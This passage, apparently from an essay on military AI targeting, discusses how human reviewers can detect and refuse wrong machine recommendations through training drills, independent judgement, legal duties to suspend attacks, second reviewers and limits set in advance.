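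The example supports Hovd on character more than on expertise. Thompson could see that a massacre was taking place, but a reviewer with an equally good upbringing may not notice a wrong label on a satellite image. So Vallor's point about overriding holds even if people bring their courage from civilian life, because they still have to recognise when it is needed. One biography is also weak evidence about causes, since the killers presumably included former scouts and churchgoers.

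Hovd thinks that institutions are the more likely source of deskilling. Officers can keep their characters while new technology changes what their organisation does, just as a basketball player can become less effective without losing any ability when the league changes its rules. He points to American drone strikes, which the government defended as no different in principle from earlier airstrikes. He argues that the government left out the scale of the campaign and what it was like to live under it. A single operator might not have been able to see this, so he expects the failure to appear first among leaders. He still doesn't excuse subordinates. Following a reading of Thomas Aquinas, he holds that proper obedience is never blind, because a soldier must consider whether a command serves the common good.

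If the anonymous officials are right about the school at Minab, that case fits Hovd's account better. Analysts noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, so somebody still had the skill, but their note never reached the people choosing targets. The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza fit Vallor's account better, because an officer who mainly checks that a target is a man gets little practice at judging anything else. Both processes could be at work, and neither author measured them. Vallor herself says that whether a given technology deskills its users is an empirical question.

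### Practising a rare act

Officers who watch for missiles rarely get to practise on serious warnings. Between 1977 and 1983, American threat assessment conferences took place roughly once every 430 nights. An officer on duty one night in four would have waited nearly five years for one on average, and a habit can't form from events that far apart.

People have to form the habit of moral courage on smaller things, such as asking for a second reading, telling a superior that a figure looks wrong, or admitting an error before anyone finds it. Whether these prepare them for a lethal decision is uncertain. Sparrow reports that armed forces often train physical courage as though moral courage would follow, while Olsthoorn has argued elsewhere that the two are weakly correlated at best. Small disagreements are more like refusing a lethal recommendation than a hard march is, so practising them may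 help more, but this has not been shown. Olsthoorn also warns that stress, lack of sleep and peer pressure may influence conduct more than character does.

Rules can reduce the courage a refusal takes. If a rule forbids approving a target on images more than a year old, a reviewer can point to it instead of having to defend a feeling that the picture is too old. Schulzke thinks that operators who are out of danger should rely mainly on rules. Rebera and Wood disagree, because someone has to interpret a rule, and in a hard case that takes practical wisdom. Olsthoorn wants both rules and virtues, partly because following rules can stop people from seeing the moral side of what they are doing. A rule will often be enough for machine errors that have happened before, and character matters most for errors that nobody thought to write a rule about.

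Armed forces also teach virtue through moral exemplars, people whose conduct others can imitate. Rebera and Wood want more recent exemplars and tell the story of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee whom Ukrainian drone pilots hunted along his trench in 2023. He raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots feared a trick but hesitated, officers of their brigade conferred, and he was soon heading to Ukrainian positions as a prisoner. The story illustrates mercy well but moral courage less well, because the pilots' superiors gave the order to spare him.

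People can learn the wrong lesson from an exemplar if they copy the act without the reasons. It would be dangerous for an officer to learn from Petrov to dismiss satellite warnings, but asking whether a warning fits what the real event would look like is useful with any machine. Famous exemplars are also a biased sample, since people rarely celebrate a careful refusal that turned out wrong or an officer who withdrew an objection when the evidence changed. Captain Hattan, whose radio protest persuaded headquarters to restrain the Vincennes a month before the shootdown, would be a useful addition, though few people have heard of him, probably because that encounter ended without harm.

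## Preparing people and institutions for justified refusals

Captain Hattan's protest on 2 June 1988 worked because he could reach a headquarters with the authority to agree with him. A reviewer who doubts a machine's recommendation also needs someone to report the doubt to and grounds for raising it. The law of war provides some of those grounds.

### What a doubter must do

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists this duty alongside the duty to verify targets beforehand. Forces must also stop if the expected harm to civilians turns out to be excessive compared with the military advantage, according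 to Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross also lists the duty to cancel as Rule 19 of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Soldiers must also refuse an order they believe to be unlawful, according to ICRC teaching material. A soldier who obeys such an order is guilty of a war crime if he knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, what made it unlawful. At the International Criminal Court, a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners, can never excuse a war crime. Otherwise, armies depend on obedience. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026) counts the duty to carry out orders among the rules that make armed forces efficient.

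Most doubts about a machine's recommendation fall well short of showing that an order is manifestly unlawful. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building that software has nominated and a database lists as a barracks. The reviewer notices that the record is ten years old and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the building is still a barracks. That is below the 90 per cent threshold used earlier, so she should refuse. But the order looks lawful, and it has not become apparent that the building is civilian, so the law does not plainly require her to refuse.

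Her best legal argument is that nobody has finished verifying the target. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If she says "We haven't looked at this site since 2016", the commander can order a new image. Calling the order unlawful would accuse him of a crime, and by her own estimate she would probably be wrong.

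Official policy on AI gives less help to someone who refuses a machine's recommendation. *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kuennen, 2023) quotes the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for appropriate human judgment, but this requirement doesn't give operators a right to refuse. The directive also calls for regular operator training and realistic testing, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026).

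Governments that endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding, US-led statement, agreed to train people who use or approve military AI systems to reduce the risk of automation bias. Diplomats at the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons have also discussed automation bias, but those talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so an agreement might not cover software that only recommends targets.

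### Training on the machine's mistakes

An armed force can start with training, which requires no change to its software or chain of command. Kuennen, who worked at US Air Force headquarters, wants large exercises to include AI failures that confront officers with serious moral problems. He considers click-through computer courses inadequate. He bases this on a model from moral psychology in which a person must notice a moral problem, judge it, want to act and then follow through. A rule can help with judging, but people learn the rest mostly by practice.

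Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff school, want officers to practise planning both with and without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes a precedent in navigation, in which the US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars and later restored it. The Navy wanted a back-up in case satellite navigation failed, and sailors who could tell when their satellite equipment was going wrong. Similarly, an analyst who can assess a building without software can keep working if the software fails and can tell when it is going wrong.

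The closest test of planted errors gives mixed support for this kind of training. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al. (2026) put cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy in the position of a gunner protecting colleagues by remote control. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried correct AI labels, some wrong ones and some none. In the first round 54 cadets saw clear footage, and in the second 27 others saw darker, blurred footage.

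The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly, but with so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. In the blurred version, the cadets reported that wrong labels had harmed their decisions 45 per cent of the time.

Many of the cadets stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, even when its later labels were right. This was reasonable here, because half of the labels in the full set of clips were wrong. But an officer who did the same with a machine that is right nine times in ten would reject a lot of good advice. The researchers suggest a reliability of 80 per cent for future experiments, and a drill should go further and use the real system's error rate where it is known.

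The cadets were misled more by what they saw than by the labels. When a figure in military clothing appeared in the clear footage, the researchers' model estimated a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if he produced a rifle but only 32 per cent if he produced a camera, so most cadets would have shot the man with the camera. Those estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but correct labels made no significant difference. The researchers attribute the mistakes to the camera's unusual shape. Training people only to doubt the machine would not help with this kind of mistake, which a gunner might have avoided by trusting a correct label.

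Planted errors are still worth using. The Patriot crews needed practice at recognising when their software was wrong, and training may partly explain why the West Point cadets did better than civilians.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may never form one of her own. In a flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and others, which French and Lindsay describe, people with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97 per cent. In the earlier simulator study of the engine fire, crews with the automated checklist discussed much less information before shutting an engine down.

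One remedy is to have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the software's. Suppose 900 of 1,000 nominations are right, and a reviewer working from the raw evidence judges 80 per cent of cases correctly. She will disagree with the machine on 260 nominations, of which 180 are right and 80 are wrong. A second look at those 260, about a quarter of the list, would therefore cover four-fifths of the machine's errors.

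That works only if her errors are unrelated to the machine's. If both rely on the same outdated record, they will agree about the school next to the naval base, but their agreement won't show that either is right. The drone experiments also showed that committing to an answer doesn't make people defend it. Recording her answer helps mainly because it lets someone else see that she and the machine disagreed.

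Independent work also takes time. Two minutes on each of 1,000 nominations adds 33 hours. A headquarters that can't spare that time could do it for a random 100, which takes a little over three hours and still shows how often its reviewers and software disagree.

### Showing evidence and error rates

Once the reviewer has recorded her judgement, she needs to see why the machine's recommendation differs from it. At a minimum, the screen could show her when each image was taken, which database supplied the label and whether two sources depend on the same informant.

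Error rates also help a reviewer, if they apply to the case she is judging. Ringquist and Thompson warn that a model trained in the countryside may perform badly in a city. Suppose testers tried it on 900 rural sites, where it was wrong 2 per cent of the time, and 100 urban ones, where it was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The overall error rate would be 4.8 per cent. A reviewer in a city who saw only that figure would expect about a sixth of the errors the software makes there. Claims of testing made the West Point cadets more willing to take advice, so a misleading error rate could do more harm than giving reviewers no figure at all.

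French and Lindsay suggest that software should report facts and leave the conclusion to people. They cite a study of one minute of the killings at Haditha, Iraq, on 19 November 2005, when US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians. Shortly after a bomb killed a fellow marine, the marines failed to notice that a car was riding too high on its wheels to be full of weapons. A system could have reported that the car appeared to be civilian and was not carrying a heavy load.

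A fact the machine reports, such as how high a car is riding, can also be wrong, and a marine may trust it as readily as a verdict. But he can check the car's height by looking at it.

### A second reviewer and the right to pause

The next safeguard is another person who can challenge the order. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, a scientist told volunteers to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. French and Lindsay write that a rebellious peer or a second authority could "break the spell" of the scientist's authority, sometimes just by asking whether they should be doing this.

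Milgram's volunteers already had the evidence they needed, since they could hear that the other person was suffering, but a second targeting reviewer may have only what the first one saw. She should therefore work from different sources where possible and should not see the first reviewer's decision until she has made her own. Reviewing the 260 disagreements in the example at ten minutes each would take 43 hours, or about six people on eight-hour shifts.

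A second reviewer can also make matters worse. The first reviewer may check less carefully, and if the second's job is always to object, her colleagues will learn to discount what she says. Planners can ignore her if she works in a distant office, but if she eats lunch with them every day, she may come to share their assumptions.

When the two reviewers can't agree, they need an option between approving the strike and vetoing it. Article 57 refers to suspending an attack as well as cancelling it, so a pause has its own legal basis. Asking for ten minutes and a new image takes less courage than declaring the commander wrong, and the request is easier to agree to. If reviewers paused 50 of 1,000 nominations for ten minutes each, the delays would total about eight hours, spread over strikes that could mostly proceed in parallel.

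For this to work, the pause has to stop the next step automatically. In June 1980, the alert continued after officers had dismissed the warning. Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when the ten minutes run out. A strike on a fixed building should lapse unless a senior officer has answered the objection. A ship's crew facing a possible missile can't use that rule, because the ship would be undefended if headquarters didn't reply. The crew may have only seconds, so they must be able to call a pause on suspicion alone. Otherwise it will come too late, as the Navy's code word for friendly fire did in 2024.

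Pauses can become a way to avoid deciding. A tired or frightened reviewer could pause everything and leave the choice to her superior. Requiring her to name the fact she wants checked would discourage this, and her superior would know what to look for.

### Records and protection

If a reviewer has to explain only her refusals, she must write a paragraph to refuse a nomination but can approve one with a click. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over an incomplete log after he had correctly judged a missile warning to be false. A fairer system would require one line of reasons for every approval and refusal. At 30 seconds each, that adds about eight hours of work per 1,000 nominations. Many of the lines will be boilerplate, so a supervisor would have to read a random sample and compare it with what the strikes hit.

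The number of refusals is a poor measure of a reviewer's judgment, though commanders may be tempted to use it instead because it is easy to count. Zero refusals could come from an excellent machine or a reviewer who approves everything, and a hundred could come from a poor machine or an obstinate reviewer. The reviewer in the earlier example refused 95 of 1,000 nominations and caught 50 of the 100 wrong ones, but someone who refused 95 at random would catch only about nine or ten. A target for refusals would be no better than a target for strikes, because reviewers could meet it without looking at the evidence.

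Reviewers also need protection if a careful refusal turns out to be wrong. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, points out in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that armed forces already distinguish mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing when someone strikes the wrong target. They could judge wrong refusals the same way. A reviewer who looked at the evidence and gave a reason that others could check would face no penalty, even if the target later proved to be an enemy, but this protection would not cover a reviewer who never opened the file.

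Protection for reviewers who refuse a machine's recommendation should also cover those who approve one carefully. Otherwise refusing becomes the safer career choice, and reviewers will reject targets to protect themselves. Formal rules also can't do much about a bad posting or being shunned by colleagues. A British defence ministry handbook from 2018, written after the official inquiry into the Iraq war, teaches staff how to make a "reasonable challenge" to a plan, but whether they do so probably depends on how earlier challengers were treated.

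Kuennen would place the responsibility on commanders. He describes a workshop in El Paso, Texas, where cadets, students and philosophers spent half an hour debating who was to blame for civilian deaths involving a target-identification tool. A young officer ended the argument with "The commander." If commanders must answer for wrong strikes, they have a reason to welcome refusals that prevent those strikes. But they usually must answer for missed targets too, so their responsibility alone won't protect a reviewer who stops a strike.

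### A drill with twenty planted errors

Suppose trainers give each reviewer 200 nominations, 180 of them correct and 20 with a planted error. The errors should resemble real ones, such as an outdated record, a mislabelled vehicle or three reports that all come from one informant. Some of the correct nominations should look suspicious at first glance, so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting anything odd.

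The trainers score how many wrong nominations each reviewer stops and how many right ones. They can then work out the loss, counting each missed target as 1 and each wrong strike as either 9 or 1, depending on the stakes. Four invented reviewers show why both scores matter:

| Reviewer | Wrong ones stopped (of 20) | Right ones stopped (of 180) | Total refusals | Loss if a wrong strike counts 9 | Loss if a wrong strike counts 1 |
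|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 14 | 9 | 23 | 63 | 15 |
| Refuses at random | 2 | 21 | 23 | 183 | 39 |
| Rubber-stamps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 173 | 21 |
| Obstinate | 17 | 90 | 107 | 117 | 93 |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer refuse equally often, but the careful one is by far the best of the four, while the random one does slightly worse than approving everything. The obstinate reviewer catches the most errors but also blocks strikes on half of the good targets. That is still better than approving everything if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target. If the two are equally bad, as they might be for a crew defending a ship, the obstinate reviewer is by far the worst of the four.

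A drill with twenty planted errors is enough to identify a rubber-stamper with some confidence. A reviewer who can catch half the errors would catch five or fewer of the twenty only about 2 per cent of the time. With only five planted errors, the same reviewer would catch one or none in about 19 per cent of drills, so trainers would often accuse the wrong person. Even a drill with twenty errors can't show whether a reviewer who catches 14 is better than one who catches 12.

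Trainers can't tell from scores alone why a reviewer refused, so they should check whether the reason she gave matches the planted fault. They should then show her new evidence that some of the targets she rejected were valid, such as a new image showing launchers parked outside. If she still won't withdraw a refusal, she is more likely being obstinate than careful.

In a second session, an officer playing the commander could add pressure by praising the software, asking for more targets and complaining about each delay. Afterwards the trainers ask each reviewer in private how likely she thought each nomination was to be correct. Suppose the careful reviewer now stops only 6 wrong nominations but privately doubted 14. She kept quiet about 8 of them, so she needs protection, courage or a better commander. If she privately doubted only 6, the pressure stopped her from noticing the others, and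 more time would help her more than courage. The experiments on yielding to machines could not show which of these had happened.

The drill also has to cover cases where overriding the software means using force. In another list, the software clears 200 objects as harmless, but 20 of them are attackers. Without this list, trainers would reward people who always hold fire.

If the real software is wrong once in 100 nominations, a drill with errors in one of every ten nominations will make reviewers more alert than they are at work. At the real rate, a drill would need 2,000 nominations to include 20 errors. Trainers could spread the test nominations over several weeks of live work, but then a planted target might reach someone who can fire on it. They would have to block every planted target automatically and keep the test data separate, or risk a repeat of NORAD's false alarm of November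 1979. Reviewers who know about the drill may also assume that a strange nomination is only a test.

### Software that only offers options

French and Lindsay would change what the software does as well as how people check it. They want AI to always give a human decision-maker more than one option, because a single option "becomes the voice of authority". A commander under stress may see only two choices, to strike now or lose the target. Software could add others, such as following the target's vehicle or waiting until it leaves a crowded street, and set out the case for and against each. It could also give troops reminders, for example that civilians are probably present or that the rules forbid them to fire first.

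This would ease the triage trap but not remove it, since the software still chooses the options. If it lists three ways of bombing the same building, it offers no alternative to bombing it. The list would have to include not striking and waiting for a specific check, and the commander would need a way to see what the software had left out. Ranking the options would bring back most of the problem, because people would tend to pick the first.

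People could also come to depend on the reminders French and Lindsay propose. If the software usually warns of civilians, troops may take the lack of a warning to mean there are none. French and Lindsay argue for their proposal but do not test it. It suits a planning staff with an hour much better than a Patriot crew with a minute.

### The case for control in advance

Santoro thinks most of this effort comes too late. He argues that high stakes usually come with little time and poor information, which is when a person at a screen is least able to correct a machine. He therefore disputes the common assumption that higher stakes call for more human approval at the moment of firing. He calls real-time override "structurally fragile" and wants people to exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they set a system's limits, test it and approve it for use.

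Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The colour means little, so they look at how the van moves, when it appears and whether it behaves differently from local traffic. Defenders of human control say that only a person can weigh such cues. Santoro answers that if the cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model. If they are not, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue, which is a bad basis for killing anyone.

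Critics reply that combat is too varied for any model to learn. Santoro thinks this objection applies as much to human judgement as to software. If a situation is too new for a system trained on extensive operational data to handle, he sees no reason to expect one tired operator to do better.

Finally, he argues that the people responsible for doctrine and the rules of engagement should decide how to balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of killing civilians, since no system can eliminate both. If each operator decided alone, one might strike a van that the operator on the next shift would spare.

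Santoro would keep people on watch but change their job to looking for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in the pattern of engagements, and stepping in when it was. They would not second-guess individual shots. He believes this satisfies Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person in the loop for every use of force.

The evidence for his view is stronger than his article suggests, because he cites no experiments. Most of the Australian cadets would have shot a man holding a camera. The reviewer improved a list with 100 errors but made a list with 10 errors slightly worse. At Minab, a limit set in advance could have worked where a brave reviewer probably would have failed. If the targeting system had been set to reject any site without a recent image, somebody would have had to look at the football pitch.

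### What prior limits cannot foresee

Santoro's argument applies to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", but many of the best refusals come from people who have more. The acting sergeant saw a child in what everyone else took for a parcel. An analyst may remember a note in another database, or hear from a colleague that a family moved in last week. Designers cannot build in facts that arise after the system is designed.

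According to Diakonia, the law also requires forces to take account of new circumstances on the ground rather than rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm. The duty to suspend an attack would make little sense if all the important judgements were over before the attack began. Article 57 leaves room for Santoro's limits, but forces could not comply with it if nobody could stop the system in time.

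An operator facing something unfamiliar only has to recognise that it is outside what the testers tried and hold fire until someone has checked. She does not have to classify it better than the software does, which partly answers Santoro's point about new situations. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, this is much easier than identifying it correctly. But holding fire could be fatal when an object is closing on a ship, and his argument for rules set in advance is strongest in such cases.

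French and Lindsay also object that an attack may be lawful and within every limit but still wrong, and they want people to remain able to say so. Santoro could reply that such judgements vary between operators. They do, but a fault in a preset limit affects every strike until someone corrects it.

Monitoring for system-wide failure is too slow to replace individual refusals. Suppose software that is normally wrong in 10 per cent of strikes starts to be wrong in 20 per cent. After 100 strikes, a monitor would find about 20 errors instead of the expected 10, which is enough to make bad luck an unlikely explanation. By then, about ten additional strikes have hit the wrong targets, and the monitor can count the errors only if someone has investigated what each strike hit. Those investigations can take months, while at 1,000 strikes a day the first 100 take less than two and a half hours.

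Santoro's monitors would learn of problems sooner from the people who review individual targets. If five reviewers in one morning stop nominations because the same database is out of date, a supervisor has good reason to check it before anyone knows what the earlier strikes hit. The monitors would lose that warning if reviewers could no longer stop individual strikes.
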